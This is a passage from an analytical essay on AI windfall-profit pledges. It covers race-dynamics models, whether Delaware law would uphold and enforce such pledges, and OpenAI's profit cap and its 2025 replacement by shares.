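That conclusion is too strong, because a leader may be willing to sign some late pledge and still want to escape the full pledge it signed early. With a donation enmity of 0.2, the leader gets 0.8 under a full pledge. Without a pledge, its payoff equals its safety level, which is more than 0.8 if its lead is above 0.4. With two firms and a maximum capability of 2, the lead is that large in 64 percent of races. In 56 percent of races, the lead is at least 0.5, so the leader could take full precautions without a pledge and would gain nothing by donating.

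Bova and colleagues recognise that a leader who is already safe loses from the clause, and that leaders in general would want to weaken a strong early pledge. Their model therefore gives no reason to think that self-interest would make leaders keep an early pledge, so courts would have to enforce it.

A leader has a reason to escape the pledge only when its safety without the pledge would be above 0.8. If one did escape, the race would therefore remain fairly safe, but the causes would lose all the money pledged to them.

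### If only one firm signs, or nobody trusts the winner

In the model, every firm has signed the pledge. The same reasoning can show what happens if only one firm signs. Suppose again that the firm pledges half the prize.

| Who has signed | Winner's safety |
|---|---|
| Neither firm | 0.40 |
| Only Birch, which is behind | 0.45 |
| Only Alder, which is ahead | 0.57 |
| Both | 0.72 |

Alder's pledge raises safety more than Birch's because Birch decides whether to overtake, and Alder's pledge makes losing less bad for Birch. A leading firm could therefore make the race slightly safer by signing alone, but only if its rival would rather see the money go to the causes than to the leader. If Birch is indifferent between the two, safety stays at 0.40.

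Bova and colleagues also assume that the winner pays. If firms think there is only a 50 percent chance of that, a pledge of half has the same effect as a pledge of a quarter that is sure to be paid, and safety reaches 0.51 instead of 0.72. Doubts about whether a distributor could beat such a rich firm in court would therefore weaken the pledge's effect on the race itself.

The third assumption is that a disaster hits every firm equally hard, whoever causes it. Extinction would, and Bova and colleagues mention a complete ban on the technology as a milder case. But many accidents would mainly harm the public. Suppose Alder and Birch each value winning at 100, a rival's victory at 50 and a disaster at 0, so enmity is 0.5. If outsiders bear much of the harm and a disaster leaves each firm at 40, a rival's victory is only slightly better than a disaster. Enmity rises to 0.83 and the winner's safety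 falls to 0.24. The half pledge now raises safety to only 0.40, the level at which the original race began.

If an accident would ruin only the company responsible, the runner-up would instead have a reason to wait, since it might take over the market.

The model also has no way for a firm to earn a windfall without risking a disaster. A firm that earned one with safe products would pay the same share, and its pledge would not have improved safety.

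### A prize for the chief executive

Bova and colleagues assume that donation enmity is the same for winners and losers. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, challenges this assumption. It argues that the winning firm's chief executive would in practice decide where the donations went, which would alarm rivals.

Without a clause, a founder who owns 10 percent of a company has a $10 share of every $100 of profit. If the company has pledged half its profits, that share falls to $5, but the founder now directs another $50 of charitable spending. Although the founder can't spend that $50 on personal luxuries, very rich people often care more about politics and other causes. The money would also come from a broad group of shareholders, including pension savers. A competitor who detests the founder's politics would have more reason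 to race than without the pledge.

A pledge doesn't change the payoffs if the winner values donations exactly as much as its own profits, because it controls them, and its rivals dislike those donations exactly as much as they dislike its victory. The winner still gets s and the loser (1 − e) × s, so Alder's safety is 0.40 whether the firms have pledged nothing or everything.

The pledge lowers safety if rivals dislike the winner's causes even more than its victory. With a donation enmity of 0.7 for the loser and 0 for the winner, a half pledge reduces it from 0.40 to 0.33. The essay also suggests that control of the fund would make winning more attractive than before. If that control made victory worth 50% more to the winner and left the loser's payoff unchanged, safety would fall to 0.30.

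One commenter replied that the Oxford designs send the money to a trust outside the developer's control. The essay's author answered that no firm was known to have set up such a binding trust, and that management would strongly influence its make-up. The author expected board oversight to stop little more than flagrant abuses. Many technology companies have boards full of the founder's friends, or founders with extra votes. Another commenter suggested letting shareholders direct the money in proportion to their holdings. The author agreed that this would weaken the incentive to race, but shareholders who already gave to charity could count the windfall towards what they would have given anyway.

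The essay's own remedy is for all firms to name the same beneficiaries in advance. It runs through several candidates and finds none of them ideal:

- equal cash payments to everyone in the world, which would be hard to organise
- equal payments to all Americans, or a transfer to the US government, either of which draws a somewhat arbitrary line
- the United Nations, which represents most people but would waste a lot of the money
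- investors in all the competing AI firms, which would reduce the incentive to race but probably break competition law
- a permanent holding in the world's stock markets, which would mainly benefit other investors

If firms pledged to common beneficiaries, Bova and colleagues' assumption would hold, since the donation would be the same whoever won. Even if the causes were unpopular, with both firms giving the beneficiary a donation enmity of 0.5, a half pledge would still raise safety from 0.40 to 0.60. A recipient that every firm finds mediocre is better for calming a race than one that the winner strongly favors and its rivals strongly oppose.

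### Investors and firms that have not signed

O'Keefe and colleagues worried that investors would prefer firms that had not signed a windfall clause. This handicap grows with the size of the pledge, so the pledges that could calm a race are also the most likely to drive investors away. In the Oxford example of a firm earning $5 trillion, the clause takes about a tenth of profits, so investors should want a discount of at most that much. With a pledge of 65 percent, the firm would have to sell nearly three times as large a stake to raise the same money from investors who were paying only for the windfall.

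If every firm signed, a safer race would make up for part of the loss. When Alder and Birch both pledge half, Alder's shareholders can expect 0.5 × 0.72, or 36 percent of the prize, compared with 40 percent without a pledge. They give up half of any windfall but lose only a tenth of their expected return, because Alder is much more likely to succeed.

The Oxford remedy, which is to pay the charity in shares and give new investors a prior claim, would not help much. Issuing shares to the charity dilutes everyone else's stake by as much as the charity receives, and a company can always sell shares to raise cash or use cash to buy shares back. A prior claim is valuable mainly when a company can't pay everyone in full, but the clause applies only when it has plenty of money.

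New investors would be fully protected if their shares were exempt from the pledge, but each exempt share makes the pledge smaller. Suppose a start-up with 100 shares pledges half its profits and later sells 300 exempt shares. The pledge then applies to only a quarter of the company, so the causes receive 12.5 percent of the profits. The company could then sell more exempt shares and use the money to buy back the original ones, until almost nothing was left of the pledge.

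Bova and colleagues propose an assurance contract, in which each party's promise takes effect only when enough others have made the same promise. Crowdfunding works similarly, since backers pay only if a project reaches its target. In their version, a firm owes money only if it earns a windfall and all its competitors have signed. A firm can sign first without risk, because signing puts it at no disadvantage until every competitor has signed, and after that investors have no unpledged competitor to turn to. Each firm need only decide whether it prefers a race in which all have signed to one in which none has.

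However, a single refusal releases everyone. A firm with a large lead has a reason to refuse, as the figures for late pledges show, and so does one whose leaders dislike the causes. The drafters would also have to define which companies count as competitors. If a company founded after the signing counted, it could cancel the arrangement by refusing to sign, but if it didn't count, it could attract the investors the signatories had lost.

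The assurance contract protects firms in a race, but it is much less suited to sharing the windfall, because one holdout means that no firm owes anything. Someone who mainly wants the windfall shared would prefer unconditional pledges.

### Newer models of a shared prize

Economists returned to AI races in 2025 and 2026, but few of their models include a profit pledge. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries deciding whether to race or accept a moratorium. A player that loses safely gets 1 minus the winner's advantage. That advantage has the same effect as enmity, and sharing the prize would reduce it just as it would reduce enmity. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment. In the pattern of behaviour it examines, the firm behind always races, while the leader runs a chosen distance ahead of what is safe and then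 pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. The leader pauses because it fears a disaster, even though the firms don't share the prize.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) discusses windfall clauses. In its model, two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can. A disaster would harm both players equally, whoever deployed first. Because this harm is the same for a player who goes first or second, it cancels out when the player compares the two options, and even the prospect of an enormous disaster deters neither player. In the race between Alder and Birch, by contrast, the danger restrains Birch, because Birch can overtake Alder only by releasing a less safe system.

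Suppose deployment costs 1, a disaster would cost each player 10, and the system has an even chance of being safe. Tan's formulas imply players will deploy as soon as the prize is worth 2, although deployment benefits them jointly only if the prize is worth at least 22. They would wait until it was worth 22 if the player that came second were guaranteed 45 percent of it. If a disaster cost each player 100, the second player's share would have to be 49.5 percent to prevent rushing, and with an equal split neither player would ever rush.

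In Tan's model, however, the shared part goes to the losing competitor, while a windfall clause sends it to the public. Each dollar paid to the rival narrows the gap between first and second place by two dollars, since the winner has one less and the loser one more, whereas a dollar paid to the public narrows it by only one. A pledge to the public would therefore have to be twice as large, or 91 percent of the prize, to produce the same delay.

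*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a numerical model of a race between three AI laboratories. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its systems more capable. A laboratory that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but each also has a business that it keeps if a competitor wins. A catastrophe would destroy both the prize and the businesses. Gan sets the model up so that the laboratories devote half their computing power to this research and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. These figures are assumptions, taken partly from a published scenario, and Gan does not present them as estimates.

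At first the prize is half of what the laboratories have at stake. When Gan reduces that share to a quarter and changes nothing else, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. Gan does not connect this with a windfall clause, but a binding pledge by all three laboratories to give away two-thirds of the prize would have the same effect, even if they cared nothing for the recipients. Such a pledge did not change the behavior of the pure profit-seeker in the earlier model, but it works here because each laboratory also has a business to lose that the pledge does not cover.

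A pledge at the Oxford rates would again do little to ease the pressure to race. Gan measures that pressure by how much an extra month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard before a laboratory will accept the delay. The required reduction is 8.3 percentage points, and giving away a tenth of the prize would lower it to about 7.9. On Gan's figures, the chance of catastrophe would stay between 66 and 75 percent.

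The prize also matters less if the technology is less dangerous. Gan compares the race with a rule that sets the same pace for all three laboratories. Competition for the prize accounts for about 65 percent of the extra risk from racing when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, and about 44 percent when that chance is 25 percent. Most of the remainder arises because each laboratory ignores the danger that its speed creates for the others, and giving away profits does not change that.

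## Whether Delaware law would uphold the pledge

O'Keefe and colleagues based their legal argument mainly on the law of Delaware, the state where the most large American companies are incorporated. A company's state of incorporation sets its directors' duties, wherever its offices are. Suppose that Alder is an ordinary Delaware corporation and signs the Oxford clause with an independent charity as the distributor. A pension fund that owns Alder stock sues, claiming that the directors have given away the fund's money. No court has heard such a case, so lawyers must predict the result from rulings about a museum, several mergers and a shipping contract.

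### The power to give

Section 122(9) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* allows every corporation to make donations "for the public welfare or for charitable, scientific or educational purposes". This weakens the argument the fund might begin with, that a business has no power to give its money away. That argument might well have succeeded in the past, because the law once treated charitable gifts as beyond a board's powers, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 122*.

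Even if directors have the power to make the pledge, they can misuse it. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains that directors of an ordinary corporation may consider the public only as far as doing so advances the stockholders' financial interests. Alder's board should therefore record how it expects the pledge to benefit stockholders, for example by attracting researchers or making expropriation less likely. If it records only a wish to help humanity, the fund has a better case.

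Courts rarely examine such reasons closely. Under the business judgment rule, a judge defers to well-informed directors who have no personal stake in a decision, even if its benefit to the company is intangible or uncertain. O'Keefe and colleagues found no modern case in which an American court struck down a corporate gift. Courts have let managers direct company money to their favourite charities, and to charities on whose boards they sit. The rule would probably not protect a gift to a charity that employed the director who approved it.

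Delaware courts also require a gift to be reasonable in size, and they use the federal tax rules as a guide. Those rules let a corporation deduct gifts of up to 10 percent of its taxable income. The only Delaware case on the point, *Kahn v. Sullivan*, concerned Occidental Petroleum, which had agreed to pay for a museum to house the art collection of its chairman, Armand Hammer. The parties disagreed about whether the gift came to 7 percent of the company's net income or between 15 and 17 percent. Delaware's Court of Chancery found the gift reasonable without choosing between the figures, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision in 1991.

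The case is a weaker precedent than it looks because the judges were deciding whether to approve a settlement between Occidental and its stockholders. They did not have to decide whether the gift would have survived a full trial.

At the illustrative Oxford rates, Alder's payment would stay below 10 percent of its profits until those profits passed about 1.9 percent of gross world product. Even a judge who considered only the final amount might therefore accept a payment in that range. The share reaches 18.1 percent when profits are 10 percent of gross world product, slightly above the higher estimate in *Kahn*. Pledges large enough to ease an AI race, at half the winner's gains or more, are far beyond anything a Delaware court has approved.

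### What the directors knew when they signed

O'Keefe and colleagues explain that the Oxford argument for judging the pledge by its expected cost at signing, rather than its final cost, rests on the purpose of the business judgment rule. If judges punished directors for every risk that turned out badly, directors would avoid worthwhile ones, and stockholders would earn less.

O'Keefe and colleagues compare the pledge to stock options, which give an employee the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. In 2005 Facebook granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options at six cents a share. By their calculation, he used them to buy 120 million shares in 2012 and 2013 and gained about $5.3 billion before tax. Earlier in 2005, investors had valued the whole company at $100 million. Paying him $5.3 billion that year would have been absurd, but giving him a small chance of receiving that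 much was an ordinary way to pay a founder.

The analogy to stock options supports the point about timing, but it doesn't show that a pledge is worth its cost. A company grants options in return for work, and the recipient can raise the share price by doing that work well. Alder gets only goodwill and political safety from the distributor, and both are harder to value than work.

If Alder had a one in ten chance of a windfall within a decade, its directors would struggle to show that goodwill was worth the pledge's expected cost of about $207 billion. They could reply that the danger of expropriation grows as the windfall approaches, which makes a promise that reduces it more valuable. They could add that the pledge would still cost only about a tenth of the windfall's expected value, which is close to the tax guide. A judge who compared the cost with Alder's present income would be less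 persuaded, especially if Alder was losing money and had no taxable income.

The pension fund could also use Alder's own statements against it. If Alder's chief executive had told investors that a world-changing system was three years away, the fund would quote that to show that the directors did not believe the pledge was cheap.

The fund would have to sue soon, because Delaware courts normally allow three years from the wrongful act to claim that directors breached their duties. In *Kahn v. Seaboard Corp.*, a stockholder sued in 1990 over a 1986 contract that chartered seven of the company's ships for ten years, allegedly to benefit insiders. He argued that the wrong continued for as long as the company carried out the contract. The court disagreed, because payments under a valid contract are obligations and the only possible wrong was making the contract.

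Under this rule, the pension fund has to sue within the first three years, when the windfall is probably still remote and the pledge looks cheap, because it will be too late to sue once the windfall arrives. A judge can depart from the three-year period in unusual circumstances, and might be tempted to do so over a payment of hundreds of billions of dollars. If Alder later agreed to increase its pledge, stockholders would presumably have another three years to challenge the increase.

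### Why a promised gift can bind

Suppose the fund loses or never sues, and Alder's directors were entitled to make the promise. The distributor still needs a contract that a court will enforce against the company. Contract law determines whether it has one, and the parties can choose another state's contract law.

Courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in return, which lawyers call consideration. A promise to make a gift fails that test. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the clause could be made a regular contract by having the distributor take on duties of its own, such as setting up programmes and publicising the signatory's generosity. If Alder and Birch signed together, each firm's promise could also serve as consideration for the other's.

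A pledge might be legally binding even if it is purely a gift. Section 90 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of American contract law that judges often follow, covers promises that the maker should expect others to act on. If someone does act on such a promise, a court can enforce it where that is the only way to avoid injustice. Under the section, a promise to a charity can be enforced without proof that anyone acted on it. In one of the section's examples, a donor promises a university $100,000 in five instalments during a fund-raising campaign and dies after paying two. The university can collect the rest from the estate.

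California and New York are stricter than Delaware and require proof that the charity or someone else acted because of the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues think a windfall clause would be enforceable there too, since the pledge would have led people to set up the distributor or persuade other firms to sign.

Section 90 allows a court to limit the remedy "as justice requires", a drawback that matters more for a windfall clause than for a university campaign. A distributor that had spent $20 million on offices and staff in reliance on Alder's promise might recover that sum and little more. If it had given consideration for the promise, it could ask for everything the contract provides. Drafters therefore have a good reason to give the distributor real duties, even though the clause might bind without them.

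### Blocking the payment

Years later Alder earns $5 trillion and owes about $488 billion. The pension fund asks the Court of Chancery for an injunction, an order forbidding the company to pay. The fund would have to show that the pledge was unlawful, that the payment would cause irreparable harm, and that the injunction would be fair to everyone it affected.

Irreparable harm is harm that money cannot fairly compensate for. A calculable financial loss does not normally qualify, however large. Delaware judges make an exception for a threatened breach of directors' duties, which they apparently treat as irreparable in itself. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore expect the case to depend on fairness, particularly the distributor's rights under the contract.

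The legal argument relies on rulings about mergers. The oil and gas company El Paso had agreed to merge with Kinder Morgan and had promised not to seek other buyers. Its stockholders asked the court to let El Paso look for a better offer while keeping Kinder Morgan bound in case none appeared. The judge thought the stockholders would probably win at trial and would suffer irreparable harm without the order. He still refused it, because Kinder Morgan had never agreed to such a bargain.

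In *Revlon*, by contrast, the court blocked two contractual promises to a friendly bidder. The cosmetics company's directors were resisting a hostile takeover, and they had promised the friendly bidder an option on valuable assets and a fee if the deal collapsed. O'Keefe and colleagues attribute the different outcome to the friendly bidder's conduct, since it had worked with Revlon to shut out the competing offer.

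An independent charity that had spent years preparing to distribute the money would look more like Kinder Morgan, while a foundation run by Alder's founder that had helped write the pledge to make a takeover less attractive would look more like Revlon's friendly bidder. The businesses in the merger cases were also giving something in exchange, and courts have long protected an innocent buyer better than the recipient of a gift. O'Keefe and colleagues say flatly that a Delaware court will not block the payment. That is more likely if the distributor is independent, but no merger case settles the question.

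The fund could also sue under section 124 of the Delaware Code, which lets a stockholder challenge an act that was beyond the corporation's powers. A court may then cancel the contract if that is fair, and may award the other party compensation for its losses, but not for the profits it expected from the deal. This challenge would probably fail because section 122(9) expressly permits donations. If it succeeded, the distributor could be compensated for its expenses instead of receiving the windfall.

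Even if signing the pledge was lawful because its expected cost was small, handing over $488 billion in a single year looks like the kind of gift that a board may not make. O'Keefe and colleagues consider two answers. The first is that directors may never make a promise that could later require them to breach their duties, however unlikely that is. The second is that a payment is lawful if the promise behind it was reasonable. They prefer the second because directors constantly make commitments that may turn out badly. *Kahn v. Seaboard* supports this view, since it treats payments under a valid contract as debts.

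On this view, Delaware law does not require Alder's directors to break the agreement, but it may not stop them from breaking it. A board that refused to pay because it expected to save money by going to court would also be making a business decision. The stockholders would have little reason to object, so only the distributor could make Alder pay.

### Making Alder pay

The legal case is weakest here, according to *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an essay that a law student posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay deals with English law but predicts similar trouble in other countries with the same legal tradition. Suppose Alder thinks it has only a one in ten chance of defeating the distributor in court. Paying would cost it $488 billion, while refusing would cost it about $439 billion on average, a saving of nearly $49 billion before legal costs. Economists call this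 efficient breach. The essay acknowledges that the calculation leaves out the public spirit of Alder's staff and the damage to its reputation.

A larger penalty would make refusing less attractive, but English courts won't enforce a penalty that is far out of proportion to what the innocent party stood to lose, and American courts have a similar rule. Courts would probably not enforce a term that doubled Alder's bill whenever it paid late.

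The distributor would have a fairly simple case once the windfall was in Alder's accounts, because the formula gives an exact sum. Greenman, a commenter on the essay, raised a harder example, in which a well-informed shareholder believes that one of Alder's divisions has a 30 percent chance of triggering the clause soon, while hardly anyone else expects it. In the essay's version, a majority shareholder makes Alder transfer the division to a company that has not signed the pledge, and Alder's owners receive shares in that company in return. The owners would then keep their stake in any windfall from the division, even though Alder itself would never earn it.

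The distributor would have to sue before any windfall existed. English courts award damages for a lost chance, but not if the chance was "remote speculation", and the damages cover only losses that seemed reasonably likely when the parties made the contract. A judge who had never seen a company earn 1 percent of world output might value the lost chance at nothing. A court could instead order Alder to keep its promise, a remedy called specific performance. The court would not do this if it meant breaking a contract with an innocent buyer, or if the distributor had given nothing for the pledge.

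The essay proposes two fixes. The contract could leave the size of any damages to a panel of experts, although Alder would push for sceptics on the panel and would know more about its own progress than the experts did. The contract could also state that both sides regard a windfall as more than remote speculation, but the author suspects that an English court would reject such a statement as a disguised penalty.

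In Delaware, Alder's directors defend the pledge against stockholders by arguing that a windfall was very unlikely when they signed, while the distributor claims damages for an early breach by arguing that it was reasonably likely. A sentence in the contract that helped the distributor would therefore give the pension fund its best evidence. Both arguments could succeed, because a 5 percent chance might be low enough for the directors' defense and high enough for the distributor's claim, but only a narrow range of probabilities would satisfy both. Paying in shares avoids part of the difficulty, because English courts treat some kinds of shares as unique and are readier to order a company to hand them over than to order it to pay cash.

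The distributor might also choose not to sue. It is normally the only party with a contractual right to the money, and the two sides to a contract can cancel or change it whenever both agree. Alder could offer $50 billion immediately in return for a release from the pledge. A distributor with urgent projects, or with Alder's friends on its board, might accept. A term forbidding changes would not prevent this, because the two parties could agree to remove that term too.

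Drafters could make a release harder to obtain by giving several independent charities their own right to sue and requiring all of them to consent. They could also make Birch a party, but a losing competitor has little reason to spend money enforcing a payment to charity, and Alder could pay it not to sue.

The essay was part of *Towards a Worldwide, Wateright Windfall Clause*, a planned study of seven legal systems that its author shelved in 2023. The author warned that a student's analysis needed checking by an experienced barrister.

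### Delaware law since 2020

Delaware has since changed its company law in ways that mostly help a signatory. Section 122(18) of the Delaware Code, added in 2024, lets a corporation agree by contract with a current or future stockholder to restrict its own actions or to obtain someone's consent before acting. Without that section, such promises can conflict with section 141(a), which puts the board in charge of the business unless the law or the company's charter provides otherwise.

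If Alder gave the distributor some shares, it could use the new section to promise not to sell its AI systems without the distributor's approval. That would help close the gap that lets a signatory sell out early to a firm that has not signed. But the distributor must be acting in its capacity as a stockholder, and a court might doubt that a charity holding one token share was doing so. The contract also may not contradict the charter.

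The 2025 changes protect deals in which an insider has a personal interest, so they would matter if Alder's founder also ran the distributor. Under the new section 144, the directors can protect such a deal by getting informed approval from fellow directors or stockholders who have no stake in it. The rules are somewhat stricter if the founder controls the company. A deal that qualifies is safe from court orders and damages claims based on the conflict, as Open Casebook explains, but the pension fund could still object to the size of the gift. The protection also covers deals made before the change, except those already in court by February 17, 2025, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law* (2025).

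The same reform narrowed stockholders' right to see company records. According to BCLP's *Delaware Adopts Safe Harbors for Conflicted Transactions*, a company may now redact material unrelated to the stockholder's stated purpose and impose reasonable confidentiality terms. This could make the pension fund's case harder to prepare, because the fund would want the minutes in which Alder's directors discussed the odds of a windfall.

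Alder could also ask its stockholders to approve the pledge, as Anthropic has arranged to do with its own. Investors who were fully informed when they voted for the pledge would have little ground to complain about it later. Those who buy shares afterwards know about the pledge and should pay less because of it. Alder could go further and write the pledge into its charter, but its board and stockholders could later vote to remove it unless the distributor had a veto.

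### Public benefit corporations

Alder could instead be a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects and a public purpose named in its charter. Delaware created the form in 2013 and made it easier to adopt in 2020, according to Cooley. Anthropic uses it, and Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* lists AI among the industries where it is now common.

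Public benefit corporation status removes the main weakness in the directors' defence, because they would no longer have to show that the pledge would pay for itself in goodwill. They could say openly that they had traded some of the stockholders' money for the public purpose. Section 365 treats them as having met their duties to stockholders if they were informed and disinterested and struck a balance that a sensible person could approve. A pledge of half of all windfall profits would be much easier to defend on that basis than under the 10 percent guide.

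Few stockholders could bring the case. Under Delaware Statutes' *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title*, plaintiffs in a suit over the balance must own at least 2 percent of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2 percent. In a private company worth $1 trillion, a 2 percent stake is worth $20 billion.

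A ruling reported in August 2026 extends this freedom to the sale of a company. Under *Revlon*, directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware corporation must seek the best price for stockholders. In *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, the Court of Chancery held that this duty does not apply to a public benefit corporation, because it conflicts with the duty to balance. Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) gives the court's reasoning. A buyer might offer more for Alder on condition that it escapes the pledge. An ordinary board would be under pressure to accept if it lawfully could, but a public benefit corporation's board could refuse.

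None of this requires a public benefit corporation to give anything away. Under section 365, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Section 365. Duties of directors*, its directors owe no duty to the people who would benefit from the public purpose. A poor family that might have received money from a windfall fund could not sue Alder for failing to set one up, or for favouring its investors when balancing the interests. The corporate form makes a generous pledge safer for directors, but the public still needs a contract to enforce it.

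Chinese company law started closer to this position. The statute that O'Keefe and colleagues examined in 2020 required every company to observe social morality and bear social responsibilities, although courts could not enforce those duties. Companies could claim national tax deductions for gifts, and some local governments gave donors credit towards a social responsibility certificate. O'Keefe and colleagues considered this a promising start but stressed that none of them was an expert in Chinese law. A revised statute took effect in July 2024, so a drafter would have to redo the analysis using the new text.

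### A firm that can defy the courts

All of this assumes that Alder obeys the court, but a company with windfall profits would have the means to resist. O'Keefe and colleagues think the clause itself helps slightly, because a firm that gives away part of its profits has less money to resist with. At the Oxford rates, however, Alder would still keep about $4.5 trillion a year, so the clause would do little to weaken it.

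Open defiance would harm even Alder, because it would still need courts to collect from its customers and to protect its software from copying, and lenders and suppliers would notice that it honored only the contracts it liked. Alder seems more likely to resist quietly, for example by appealing for years while offering the distributor a low settlement, or by asking politicians to change the rules. Delaware's legislature has just shown that it will apply new company law to old transactions. The US Constitution restricts state laws that impair existing contracts, but that particular restriction does not bind Congress.

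A tax, the main alternative to a pledge, faces the same danger. A company that can ignore the Court of Chancery may also be able to ignore a tax bill or prevent the tax from passing. But governments have stronger means of collection than a charity, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues think firms might comply with a tax more reliably than with the clause.

The distributor would be safer if it held shares or convertible bonds from the day Alder signed the pledge. To break the pledge, Alder would then have to take away property the distributor already owned, which is harder to do quietly than failing to send a payment.

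## OpenAI's profit cap and its replacement by shares

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gave a nonprofit ownership rights in advance instead of a promise to pay. From 2019 to 2025, it capped the returns of its investors and employees, and the nonprofit owned everything above the caps. The nonprofit also controlled the company, so it would not have had to sue to collect its money. In October 2025, before there was any windfall, the nonprofit exchanged that right for ordinary shares.

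### How the cap worked

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It raised $137 million in cash donations, but by 2019 its leaders thought they would need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), as OpenAI (2024) recalled in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*. They set up a business, OpenAI LP, that could take money from investors while the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company.

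Each investor negotiated a limit on their total return in advance. In the first round the limit was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $1 million could receive at most $100 million. The round raised more than $100 million, so its investors' combined limit was $10 billion or somewhat more. Employees' returns were also limited. OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create far more value than it owed to investors and employees, so by its forecast most of the money would go to the nonprofit.

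A 100-fold return is rare, but it has happened. Vox gave the example of Peter Thiel, whose $500,000 investment in Facebook made him over $1 billion when the company went public. Under OpenAI's cap he would have kept $50 million, and a nonprofit would have received the other $950 million.

Like Bostrom's original sketch, the cap left investors nothing above a set limit, but it could have started to pay out much earlier than the Oxford clause. The first investors would have reached their limit after receiving about $10 billion in total.

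The nonprofit had protections that an outside distributor would lack. Only a minority of its directors could hold a financial stake in the business, and those who did could not vote on payments to investors and employees. OpenAI warned investors in their paperwork that it had no duty to make a profit and might reinvest all its cash. The nonprofit could therefore delay everyone's payments, including its own, if it thought that would serve its mission.

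### How the limits changed

The 100-fold limit applied only to the first investors. Microsoft, which invested $1 billion later in 2019, was not among them, and OpenAI said that later investors would have different caps, Fortune (2019) reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2021 that the cap was in single digits, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online forum post. The post says it is more accurate to describe OpenAI as a company that negotiated caps with its investors than as a capped-profit company.

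Later investors had lower multiples but could collect more in total, because they put in much more money. According to Fortune (2023), Microsoft could make up to $92 billion, and venture capitalists who joined a planned purchase of existing shares could make up to $150 billion. Adding $10 billion for the first round, investors could collect about $250 billion before the nonprofit received anything above the caps. Fortune also reported that some early backers would get their investment back first, and then 75 percent of profits would go to Microsoft.

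The limits may also have been due to rise. According to the forum post, The Information and The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would grow by 20 percent a year from 2025, but OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. At that rate, a limit would grow 2.5-fold in five years and 15.4-fold in fifteen. A company whose value grew by less than 20 percent a year might never outgrow its cap, however large it became.

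OpenAI has not published the limits that were in force when it abolished them, so the profit cap failed the Oxford test of transparency.

### Why OpenAI wanted ordinary shares

By the end of 2024, OpenAI's estimate of $10 billion looked far too small. Its competitors were investing hundreds of billions, and OpenAI said that investors would supply money on that scale only for conventional shares. In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent funding rounds because of the company's structure, and that those who did invest had made it a condition that OpenAI change the structure soon. A $30 billion investment by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on the change, according to The Daily Upside.

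This is the best real-world evidence for the Oxford group's worry that investors would prefer companies that had not signed a windfall clause. But it comes mostly from OpenAI, which wanted permission to restructure, and it mixes two complaints. The lawyers wrote that the old interests were hard to understand, which is an argument for simpler paperwork. The other complaint was about the profit cap itself, and only investors who thought they might reach the cap had a reason to object to it.

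Altman gave a different reason in a letter to employees that OpenAI (2025) published as *Evolving OpenAI's structure*. He wrote that the cap had made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong AI companies. He also thought that OpenAI might eventually need trillions of dollars.

Altman's argument is weaker than it looks. The cap costs investors nothing if competition keeps OpenAI's profits too modest for them to reach the limit on their returns, and it does what it was meant to do if one company comes to dominate. Competition makes the cap harder to keep mainly because investors can turn to developers that offer unlimited returns, and they may do so for even a small chance of a huge profit.

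### What the nonprofit received

Under OpenAI's first plan, in December 2024, the nonprofit would have given up control of the company, held shares in it, and given money to causes such as health care and education. The press reported the following month that the proposed stake would be worth about $30 billion. In February 2025 Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who ran the rival developer xAI, bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers called the bid a pretext for disrupting the company's fundraising, but it made the $30 billion valuation harder to defend.

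OpenAI announced in May 2025 that its nonprofit would stay in control, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In September, its chairman said in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) that the nonprofit's stake in the company would exceed $100 billion.

The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025, and removed all limits on returns. The business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26 percent of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

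Fortune (2025) put Microsoft's stake at about $135 billion. When the cap ended, Microsoft's shares were thus worth more than the $92 billion that Fortune had reported in 2023 as the most it could ever make. They would still have been worth more if that ceiling had already risen by 20 percent, to about $110 billion.

The Foundation also received a warrant that gives it more shares only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. To reach that threshold, the share price would have to grow by about 16.6 percent a year until October 2040. OpenAI describes the warrant as a right to buy shares at a set price, and the further the market price is above that price when the warrant expires, the more shares the Foundation gets. OpenAI has not disclosed the exact price or the number of shares, but it calls the additional equity "significant".

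Besides money, the nonprofit gave up the power to decide not to sell AGI. OpenAI had previously reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI. Microsoft now has access to that technology through 2032, including any AGI that an independent panel has verified.

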